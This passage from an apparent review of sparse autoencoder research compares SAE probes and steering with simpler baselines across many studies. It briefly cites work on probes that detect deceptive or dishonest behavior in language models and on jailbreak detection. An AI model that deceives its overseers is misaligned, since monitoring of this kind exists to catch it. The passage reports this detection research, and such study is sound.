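The most favorable result for SAEs came from CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and it often looked right where it disagreed with the labels. For example, it was active on "He will can go", which the dataset labels as grammatical. The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the single latent agreed with the majority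 much more often than logistic regression did. This makes sense because a dense probe can fit wrong labels much more easily than a single latent can.

Over all the sentences, however, the latent was only about as accurate as logistic regression, so it must have made more mistakes where the labels were right. The researchers also found many mislabeled sentences by checking where logistic regression disagreed most confidently with the dataset. In the *Takeaways* post, the lead authors still call this kind of work the best current case for SAEs. The work was considerably easier with SAEs in practice because websites for browsing latents already existed. They also thought their baseline method might miss a false cue that was only the second or third most important in a dataset.

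### Pooling latents over tokens

All of these probes used only the last token of each text. That could put SAEs at a disadvantage, because a latent for some topic may be active only where the topic comes up. Anthropic's bioweapons study, by Bricken and colleagues, had avoided this problem by max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt and so picks up even a latent that is active on a single token.

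Max-pooling suits SAE latents because each one is supposed to mean something by itself. It makes much less sense for raw activations, because one coordinate's maximum may come from the third token and the next coordinate's from the fortieth, so the pooled vector needn't resemble the activation of any token. A max-pooled SAE probe can therefore beat a max-pooled raw probe simply because max-pooling is a bad way to set up the raw probe.

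Kantamneni and colleagues built a fairer opponent, which learns where in the text to look. Call the activations of the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. An attention-pooled probe learns two directions, q and v, and computes

score = a₁(x₁·v) + a₂(x₂·v) + a₃(x₃·v) + …

aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / (exp(x₁·q) + exp(x₂·q) + exp(x₃·q) + …)

The direction v measures evidence for the concept, as in an ordinary linear probe, and q determines how much each token counts. Suppose a text has three tokens, with evidence x·v of 0, 5 and 0, and x·q of 0, 4 and 0. The middle token then gets about 96% of the weight, so the score is about 4.8. A plain average would give 1.7.

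The team tested pooling on a random sample of 60 datasets. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the SAE latents across tokens raised this to 19.6%, while the baselines still used only the last token. The researchers then added attention-pooled probes to the baselines and chose between pooled and last-token versions for both methods, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

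So more than half of the apparent wins came from giving the SAE probe the whole text and the baseline probe only one token. The rest remained, so pooled SAE probes still did better than last-token ones. But the counts are small. The three percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, so the team may have counted fewer than the 60 it sampled. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% may be a difference of about five datasets.

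### Studies in which SAE probes did better

The pooling result suggests checking whether the ordinary probes in studies more favorable to SAE probes had access to the same tokens and a sensible way of combining them.

In the bioweapons study, Bricken and colleagues compared their SAE classifiers with last-token and max-pooled probes on raw activations. These probes had access to the same tokens as the SAE classifiers but lacked a good way of combining them. The team noted that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier, but didn't try it. On ordinary synthetic prompts, where the SAE advantage was slight at best, a stronger baseline could easily reverse the result. It is harder to say whether it would close the larger gap on translated and encoded prompts. Kantamneni's team couldn't check because it had no access to the data, and suggested that Anthropic's dataset might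 be one of the few on which SAE probes win.

Bricken's team was also cautious about its own result, calling raw activations a strong baseline, possibly the better choice for anyone who cares mainly about performance, and warning that using SAE features adds a lot of complexity. The team also trained classifiers on the SAE's reconstruction error alone. On Claude 3 Sonnet, these did about as well as classifiers trained on the features or on the full activations, and combining features with the error closed the gap where features alone had done worse. The task-relevant information was therefore not confined to the SAE's latents. The team suggested that the L1 penalty might be the reason, because it shrinks the features' coefficients and so leaves a little of every feature in the error.

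Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closest to Google DeepMind's subject matter in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They tested jailbreak detection, harmful-prompt screening and multilingual toxicity detection on Gemma 2 models, including the 9B chat model that Google DeepMind used, using Gemma Scope SAEs. They summed each latent's values over all the tokens and recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. They then fitted a logistic regression to the ones and zeros for all the latents, rather than choosing a few.

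On the toxicity data, these classifiers reached F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for probes on raw activations. But the raw probes used only the last token, while the SAE classifiers used the whole text. The same imbalance had inflated the SAE win rate in Kantamneni's experiment. A dense probe pooled over all the tokens could plausibly close the gap of about 0.05. The other baseline used word frequencies, so comparing against it can show whether the model's activations help but can't show whether SAEs do.

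The study also provides little evidence about new jailbreaks, because the team evaluated its main classifiers by cross-validation, with training and test examples from the same dataset. The team did test whether toxicity classifiers transferred to new languages, and F1 fell by 15% to 20% when the classifier had been trained on English. SAE features reached the highest scores in these transfer tests, but their scores varied more than those of raw activations, which the team described as the more stable choice. Most of the authors were at Harvard and its affiliated hospitals. None took part in the Google DeepMind work, though one held a Google fellowship and received advice from two Google researchers.

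The most substantial positive result after the announcement came from OpenAI. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, used a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model than Gemma 2 9B, and an SAE with about half a million latents that they had fine-tuned on chat data. They tested four tasks:

- detecting harassment, in passages that experts had labeled
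- detecting violence, in the same passages
- telling whether the model's answer to an obscure factual question was wrong
- telling positive film reviews from negative ones

The SAE probes used max-pooling and about 1,000 latents. They beat ordinary last-token probes on the first three tasks but did worse on film reviews when there were few labels. The authors attributed this exception to pooling. Most of the information about a review's sentiment seemed to be in the last token, so the other tokens mainly added noise. SAE probes that read only the last token did better. Smith's team had given a similar reason why pooling helped so little on harmful intent.

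Tillman and Mossing also tried "prompted probing", which the earlier studies hadn't compared with SAEs. The researcher adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trains an ordinary probe on the last token of the new text. The question leads the model to gather the relevant information there. This worked better than SAE probes when labels were scarce and about as well when they were plentiful, and combining the two methods added little. Prompted probing takes more computation to run, because the model has to process the passage again. They therefore recommended SAE probes only where that extra computation isn't feasible but training an SAE is.

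This is a real advantage for SAEs, found by people with no ties to Google DeepMind (Tillman had worked on OpenAI's own SAEs). However, the authors did not test an attention-pooled probe, though they cited Kantamneni's finding that such probes help. An attention-pooled probe needs no second pass through the model, so it would be an alternative to SAE probes in the one situation for which the authors recommend them. They did try max-pooling raw activations, which performed worse than using the last token alone. Until someone tests attention-pooled probes on the same tasks, the result shows only that max-pooled SAE probes beat simple probes on GPT-4o, not whether they beat stronger ones.

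On unfamiliar data, Tillman and Mossing's results were closer to Google DeepMind's. They trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on single messages and tested them on longer conversations. For a given score on familiar data, SAE probes did worse on unfamiliar data than last-token probes in two of four cases, both of them language tests, while prompted probes never did worse than last-token probes. These comparisons are noisy because the test set had only 522 passages before Tillman and Mossing split it by language or format.

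Together with the "living room" latent, this makes Anthropic's success with translated prompts look unusual. Anthropic's best result came from an SAE trained mostly on biology text. That training may have produced latents that track biological ideas well across languages and formats, but none of the three teams isolated the cause.

### How positive and negative results can both hold

The October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues compares the classification results of Gallifant's team with those of Kantamneni's team. It first explains the difference by the choice of baselines. The positive results come from a comparison with last-token probes, and the SAE advantage shrinks when attention-pooled probes are included. Both findings can be correct, because one concerns whether SAE features beat a common, simple probe and the other whether they beat the best available probe.

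The survey does not claim that baselines explain the whole disagreement. Both teams pooled latents over tokens, so pooling alone can't explain why their results differ. The studies also differed in their data, how they chose latents and their classifiers. Kantamneni's experiment shows that the baseline matters within one study, but showing that it accounts for the difference between studies would require matching everything else.

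One of those other differences is that Gallifant's team turned the latents into ones and zeros. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this in their own pooled experiment, it made the SAE probes worse. This was not a full replication, though, because they kept only 128 latents while Gallifant's team used all of them, and a long list of ones and zeros may preserve information that a short one loses.

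Linear probes outperformed SAE probes in Apollo Research's comparison on deceptive behavior. A weak baseline can't explain that result, because a stronger ordinary probe could only have widened the gap. A better SAE or a better way of pooling its latents might have narrowed it.

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) reported a positive result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, but it provides very little evidence about whether SAE probes outperform ordinary ones. They trained random forests (collections of decision trees) on SAE latents from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B to tell buggy Java functions from corrected ones. The forests reached F1 scores of up to 0.89 and beat both word-frequency classifiers and smaller language models fine-tuned for the task. But they did not train any classifier on the raw activations, so the success could come entirely from information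 about code already in those activations, and the SAEs may have added nothing or even lost some of it. The best score also comes from a dataset of only 90 bugs. Holding out a fifth of the data leaves about 36 functions for testing, so a single extra mistake would noticeably change the score.

### Comparisons from 2026

An SAE probe may do badly because the model doesn't have the feature, a possibility that the harmful-intent experiment couldn't rule out. Researchers can rule it out with artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides synthetic activations built from known features and trains a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common ones. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design, a Matryoshka variant, reached about 0.88. The SAE therefore did worse than probes trained with labels even though the features were present and easy to read linearly. This doesn't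 show what went wrong in Gemma, but it does show that a gap can occur when no feature is missing.

A similar gap appears in a model that doesn't process language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes SAEs trained on a physics model that analyzes signals from a neutrino detector. A linear probe predicted errors in the model's estimate of a particle's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent met the researchers' criteria for the same task. This is a demanding comparison for a single latent because the probe uses the whole activation. The researchers see the two methods as serving different purposes, with probes measuring whether information is present and SAEs isolating it in parts that people can inspect.

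In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested SAE, linear and attention probes on newer language models. They used very few examples of bad behavior and a great many of normal behavior, a situation that matters for monitoring. The tasks were spam detection on Gemma 2 9B and several Qwen3 models, and dishonesty detection on Llama 3.3 70B. They found no public SAEs for Qwen3, so they used transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input.

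With one to ten positive examples, training on all the available negative examples raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. That average covers the five best probes of any type, so it is evidence about how to train a probe, not whether to use an SAE. They also tried a second SAE on Gemma, with 262,000 latents instead of 16,000 and fewer active latents per token (a lower L0), and it did worse. This matches the earlier finding by Kantamneni's team that SAEs with more active latents per token made better probes and that a larger dictionary hardly mattered.

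## Steering and unlearning comparisons, and the rebuttals

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, so unlike probing, which only reads them, it can test whether turning up a latent makes the model behave as the latent's description suggests. Google DeepMind's reasons for deprioritizing SAE research included a study of unlearning and the steering benchmark AxBench. Outside researchers later contested the AxBench result directly.

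### What AxBench measured

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared ways of steering Gemma 2 2B and 9B toward 500 concepts. The Stanford-led team released its results in January 2025, two months before Google DeepMind's announcement, and none of its members wrote the Google DeepMind post. But the comparison included the team's own method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept from labeled examples.

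The choice of concepts favored SAEs in one respect, because every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. Each concept was the description of an existing Gemma Scope latent on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and the team steered with that latent. But these descriptions are based on the texts where a latent is active, and the latent may not affect what the model writes.

The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and a judge model (a version of GPT-4o) gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The answer's overall score is the harmonic mean:

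score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is 2 at best, and it is 0 if the score for concept, instruction or fluency is 0. Two answers from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which used the same scoring, show the effect. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a warning about drinking. The answer scored 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, which gave it 1.5 overall. With a "China" latent turned up, the model was asked to suggest places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, but wrote a guide to Beijing. That answer scored 0 for instruction and therefore 0 overall.

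The table gives AxBench's scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reprint:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: another model writes a prompt that asks for the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT: fine-tuning that learns to edit activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA: fine-tuning with small added weight matrices | 0.602 | 0.580 |
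| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means: average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Prompting was easily the best method for steering, and SAEs came last. SAEs were also uncompetitive at concept detection, which means recognizing from the activations that a text contains the concept. Difference in means was among the best methods for detection.

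The steering gap between SAEs and the simplest baseline varies a lot, however. At layer 31, difference in means, which builds a direction from labeled examples, scored only 0.158, barely more than an SAE latent. The large gaps are between SAEs and either prompting or methods that train something for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen add that comparing SAEs with prompting can seem unfair, because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. That matters for judging whether SAEs find real features, but not for someone who just wants to control a model.

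### The unlearning result

Farrell and colleagues tried to remove knowledge from a model by suppressing the relevant latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the results as mixed when the knowledge covered several topics. Farrell's coauthor Arthur Conmy had also worked on Gemma Scope, so this evidence isn't independent of Google DeepMind. One later method suppresses latents only when a classifier flags the input, and another, CRISP, builds the change into the model's weights. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who worked on CRISP, also wrote the first major rebuttal to AxBench.

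### Latents that respond and latents that act

In a May 2025 rebuttal, Arad and colleagues argued that SAEs had done badly on AxBench partly because it used the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly influence the output, and a description based on activating texts doesn't show which kind a latent is.

To separate the two kinds, the team first worked out which tokens each latent promotes. It multiplied the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into next-token scores, a technique called the logit lens, and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. It then computed two numbers for each latent:

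- The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are among those 20.
- The output score measures what happens when the latent is turned up very high on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". The team finds which of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest and computes (1 − r/V)·p, where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. (It subtracts the same quantity without steering, which is close to zero on a neutral prompt.)

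Because V is very large, the first factor is close to 1 for any likely token, so the output score is roughly the probability p.

One latent in Gemma 2 2B activated strongly on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Turning it up moderately did nothing useful, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up made the model write fluently about a girl's messy hair, as the tokens it promoted would suggest. In a sample of 100 latents per layer, high input scores were typical in early layers, high output scores were typical in late layers, and few latents had both.

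When Arad's team discarded latents with low output scores, the steered text contained about twice as many of the promoted tokens. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether turning up a latent promotes those same tokens. AxBench is a better test because a judge looks for the described concept in the steered text.

### How much of the gain came from the filter

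Arad and colleagues tested their filter on AxBench's 500 concepts with the 9B chat model, and SAE scores rose to about three times what Wu's team had reported. But much of the rise appeared before any filtering:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE score in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad's rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad's rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

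The filter accounted for most of the improvement at layer 20, but at layer 31 three quarters of the improvement came from the rerun itself. The authors suggest they may have drawn different instructions, or that scores from an outside judge model are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The order of averaging may have mattered too. By Jørgensen and Hansen's account, AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings, then averages the results over answers. Arad's team describes averaging each rating over a concept's answers first, then taking the harmonic mean. This second method never gives a lower score than the first and can give a higher one. For example, if one answer ignores the instruction and another ignores the concept, but both get the top rating of 2 on everything else, the first method scores each answer 0, for an average of 0. The second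 method averages the ratings to 1, 1 and 2, which gives a score of 1.2.

This matters because the team compared its new SAE scores with the old baseline scores from AxBench instead of rerunning the other methods in the same way. At layer 31, filtered SAEs came first among "representation-based" methods, a group that excludes prompting, LoRA and LoReFT. They scored 0.470, against 0.401 for ReFT-r1. That lead of 0.07 is much smaller than the unexplained jump of 0.25 between AxBench and the unfiltered rerun.

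The paper reports that filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20. That figure matches the ratio of the SAE score to LoRA's (0.546 / 0.602), but LoRA was not the best method in the table. Filtered SAEs reach 86.7% of the score of ReFT-r1, the best representation-based method (0.630), and about 51% of the score for prompting.

The filter also drops a concept from the average if its latent steers badly, rather than finding a better latent, while the baseline scores cover all 500 concepts. In the team's sample from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents, and the best AxBench scores needed a threshold of 0.1. Researchers can therefore use the filter to find which of an SAE's concepts are good for steering, but a concept they have already chosen may not be among them.

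Other teams have had mixed success with the filter. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, applied it to SAEs that they had trained on three models, and average steering scores rose by 70% to 80%. Because the team compared filtered and unfiltered latents under one procedure, this is good evidence that output scores carry useful information. The absolute scores were still low, at 0.255 on Gemma 2 9B. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports a less favorable result on Gemma 2 2B, using steering scores averaged over different shares of concepts kept. It tested a new filter in which a language model judges evidence about both what activates a latent and how the latent affects the output. The new filter scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter but only 23.2% higher than no filter, which implies that filtering by output score was about 6% worse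 than not filtering.

### Choosing latents with labeled data

Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, published a second rebuttal in May 2026. They suspected that the descriptions were part of the problem, so they replaced them with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They used 11 forums, on subjects such as biology, cooking and sports.

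They computed the share of each post's tokens on which each latent was active and tested how well this share predicted each tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag. They steered the 9B chat model with each of these latents at 20 strengths, using some instructions to choose the strength and others to measure the score.

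They plot the scores but don't list them. On several forums, average steering performance was roughly equal to AxBench's LoRA result of about 0.6, but below prompting. This held both at layer 32, which they had used to develop the method, and at layer 17, which they had kept out of all tuning.

Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents, using their Neuronpedia descriptions. The scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, so a more generous judge or procedure is unlikely to explain the improvement. In Arad's study, the comparable check, the unfiltered rerun, had scored well above AxBench's figures. Jørgensen and Hansen's selected latents also steered better than the random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia descriptions, so the gain didn't come only from clearer labels.

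However, clearer labels probably did help. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the Neuronpedia ones, which the authors attribute to simpler labels such as "baseball". They took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on the new concepts, where it might also have improved. The new concepts were the 50 that the SAE matched best on each forum, which is a much easier test than 500 concepts fixed in advance. When they tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs, they could not steer the model well.

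The judge also made some mistakes. For example, turning up a "Spain" latent led the model to write a Spanish comment in code, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people would be somewhat more generous than the judge model, but showed no clear bias toward any method.

Jørgensen and Hansen found that removing the output-score filter from their procedure made only a modest difference, so latents chosen purely by where they are active could steer well. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Arad's team that input activations are a poor guide to steering. AxBench had also used labels to choose latents, and this hadn't helped. The results may differ because the teams measured activity differently. AxBench used a latent's highest value anywhere in a text, which a single word can produce, while Jørgensen and Hansen favored latents that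 stay active through much of a post on the topic. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

Wang and Hu's team tested whether SAEs with easier-to-describe latents are also better for steering. One might expect this because turning up such a latent should do what its description suggests. The team used 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three models, and computed an average autointerpretation score and an AxBench-style steering score for each SAE. They then checked, for every pair of SAEs, whether the more interpretable one also steered better.

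Their measure, Kendall's rank coefficient, is roughly the share of pairs where the two rankings agree minus the share where they disagree. It was 0.298 over 4,005 pairs, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of them, compared with 50% expected by chance. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50), and there was no reliable link in the least sparse ones.

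The researchers then kept only the latents that changed the model's confidence in its next token the most, in either direction. This needs no labels, only one run of the model with the latent turned up and one without. Steering scores roughly doubled:

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

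The paper describes the new filter as 52.5% better than the output score, but that figure is the difference between the two filters' percentage gains over no filter (128% and 75%). The new filter's average score is about 30% higher. The researchers also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept whichever steered best, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new concepts.

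Among the selected latents, the coefficient linking interpretability to steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A high autointerpretation score is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE will be good for control. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a list of well-described latents as an account of what a model will do. The result doesn't show that descriptions are useless, and the authors still expect them to help with work such as filtering data.

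### Do labels defeat the purpose?

If a researcher needs labeled posts about baseball to find the baseball latent, the SAE loses the advantage of working without labels. The same posts would be enough to compute a difference in means without an SAE. Steering results that depend on labels could therefore be correct without giving anyone a reason to train an SAE.

This objection has little force against the filters of Arad's team and of Wang and Hu's team, because neither uses labeled examples of the concept. It applies fully to Jørgensen and Hansen's method. They can reply that one tagged dataset labels many latents at once, and that practical control isn't their main aim. They call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model and see it mainly as a way to check that a latent's label is right, and the tagged data is still useful for that. But they did not compute a difference in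 means from the same posts, so their study can't show that the SAE improved the steering.

Other studies did give both approaches the same kind of labels. In AxBench, latents chosen with labels scored well below difference in means at layer 20 and slightly below it at layer 31. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from a group led by researchers in Germany, shows a much larger gap on a different task. The researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score combines how often the model answers in the right language with how relevant its answers are, and 100 is perfect.

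| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference in means on activations | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Prompting in English | 67.7 |
| Prompting in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe direction | 48.6 |
| Difference in means on SAE latents | 42.3 |

Plain difference in means beat the SAE version in every one of the 32 languages. The two methods are more alike than they may seem. The SAE version takes the average latents for the target language, subtracts the average for the source language, and sends the result through the decoder. Since the decoder is linear, this gives

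D(z̄_target − z̄_source) = average ĥ_target − average ĥ_source

which is just a difference in means computed on the SAE's *reconstructions*. With a perfect SAE, the two directions would be identical. The SAE version can therefore lose because the reconstruction leaves out part of the difference between languages, or because the researchers applied the two methods differently. Lamsiyah's team points out that the selected settings used layer 20 for the plain method and layer 25 for the SAE, and that SAEs were not available for every layer. The result therefore can't isolate the SAE as the cause. It also tests a mixture of latents, and not whether one well-chosen latent can control the language.

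The best evidence that SAEs can add something even when labels are available comes from Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, two of whom also worked on the 90-SAE study. They compared four existing ways of choosing latents from labeled contrasts with two directions computed from ordinary activations. The numbers are success rates in percent:

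| Model and task | Difference in means | Probe direction | Four SAE methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5–70.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 45.0 | 47.6 | 45.1–65.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, detoxification | 67.9 | 71.4 | 72.3–80.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5–59.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.4–50.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, detoxification | 70.8 | 63.5 | 71.3–73.8 |

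At least one SAE method beat both plain directions in five of the six cases, and all four methods did in three of them. Most of the leads on Gemma are small, and picking the best of four methods gives SAEs an advantage. These methods also combine many latents (the paper tested sets of 100 to 1,500), so a user can't easily inspect what the steering direction means. The ranking of latents is also imperfect, since replacing half of the top 100 with random picks from slightly further down the list produced some sets that steered better. The paper attributes this partly to feature splitting, which can leave useful fragments of a concept with low scores. Adding latents that point in similar directions to the top ones usually raised success rates by a point or two.

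Choosing a latent may take fewer labels than computing a good direction from scratch, so an SAE could still help when labels are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for this advantage in probing and didn't find it, but none of these steering studies tested for it by varying the number of labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose settling the question by testing several SAEs under the same selection rules, alongside directions computed from ordinary activations, with the same labels and the same amount of tuning for every method.

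## Tests against random controls and known features

An SAE can score poorly on a probing or steering task because it missed the model's features or because it found them and they didn't help, and the score doesn't show which. To test more directly whether SAEs find features, some researchers train them on artificial data with known features or compare trained SAEs with partly random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods. None of its six authors worked on the Google DeepMind post.

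### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

For the artificial data, Korznikov's team defined 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions. It then trained four types of SAE: TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents rather than the number for each activation.

The team measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of squared reconstruction error to the activations' total variance. They counted a feature as recovered only if a latent pointed in nearly the same direction. The JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, or fewer than 300 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 43%, and 99.9% in a simpler version of the artificial data.

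The first abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, gave the 9% figure for SAEs in general. The revised abstract, listed for the ICML 2026 conference, limits the claim to three of the four types, which fits the data better.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions. Two different pairs of latents could rebuild the toy activation (2.6, 0.8) exactly. With thousands of latents, even random directions can reconstruct much of an activation. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically accounts for about 12% of its squared length. If each further direction accounted for 12% of what was left, ten directions together would account for 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%.

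The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts. The authors argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. They also tried the four types on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated and hierarchical. There, the average cosine similarity between true features and their best-matching latents (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.50 for the other three.

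However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, among others, on the same benchmark with its recommended settings. Almost all scored between 0.56 and 0.79 on a similar measure. The two measures may not be fully comparable, but the difference suggests that the very low recovery was partly due to how Korznikov's team trained its SAEs, and not only to the three designs.

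### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues couldn't measure recovery this way in real language models, so they trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three controls:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps every latent's direction at a random starting value. Only the encoder learns.
- The Frozen Encoder does the reverse, so a random projection determines when each latent is active.
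- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The team compared them using common metrics. For interpretability, it used GPT-4o-mini to compute autointerpretation scores for 200 latents. For sparse probing, it mainly used the single best latent to detect a concept, such as a text's language or topic.

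The third test, causal editing, starts from a fact such as Paris being in France. The researchers replace some of the latent values on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo" and check whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at keeping the others unchanged.

The best controls scored close to the fully trained SAEs on all three metrics: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for causal editing. An online summary of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs as "barely better than random baselines".

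The detailed results are less one-sided, because the best control was not the same one each time. The table shows scores for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
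| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The Frozen Decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on single-latent probing but was far behind on editing. The Soft-Frozen Decoder matched the trained SAE on editing but not on probing. Across all layers and models, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per variant, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two variants are equally good.

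The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a latent in this control can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of a feature's direction. Since those two directions are almost perpendicular, the result has a length of about 1 and a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. The authors correctly calculate that the constraint makes it practically impossible for a latent to align fully with any given feature, but it still allows substantial partial alignment.

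This partial learning seems to matter for causal editing. When the team raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and then 0.68. With frozen directions, it was about 0.55. Still, partly learned directions are enough to reach the trained SAE's score.

The editing results from the other two settings, layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, are hard to interpret. Trained SAEs and controls all scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the target fact but would always leave the others unchanged.

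### What a tie with a random control means

The random controls expose a weakness in the metrics. In single-latent probing, researchers search tens of thousands of latents for the one that best separates two classes, and some random latents will do this fairly well by chance. A score of 0.72 is therefore poor evidence of learned features if a random dictionary can reach 0.69.

But two SAEs can get the same score for different reasons. A trained SAE might have a latent for French text, while the control has one that happens to correlate with French text, and a loose enough test would score them equally. Trained SAEs also explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, so they had learned something about the activations that the controls had not. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs".

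The authors' conclusion that TopK's good recovery was an artifact of the artificial data seems too strong. They infer this because the controls for TopK stayed competitive with the fully trained version on real activations. But if these metrics can't detect recovery, TopK could be recovering many of Gemma's features without clearly outscoring the controls.

At least one later team has run such a control on its own work. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect the effects of supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. When the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with random directions, they detected the effects about as clearly, so they didn't attribute the result to the SAE's features. They still needed the trained SAE to name the features that had shifted, and the control couldn't show whether those names were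 right.

Stricter metrics may be possible. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared SAE latents with concepts that people had marked in images. Scores based on matching latents to these concepts dropped sharply when the researchers replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one. This test is easier to pass than Korznikov's, because each of Korznikov's controls still had some trainable parts.

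### How reliable the benchmarks are

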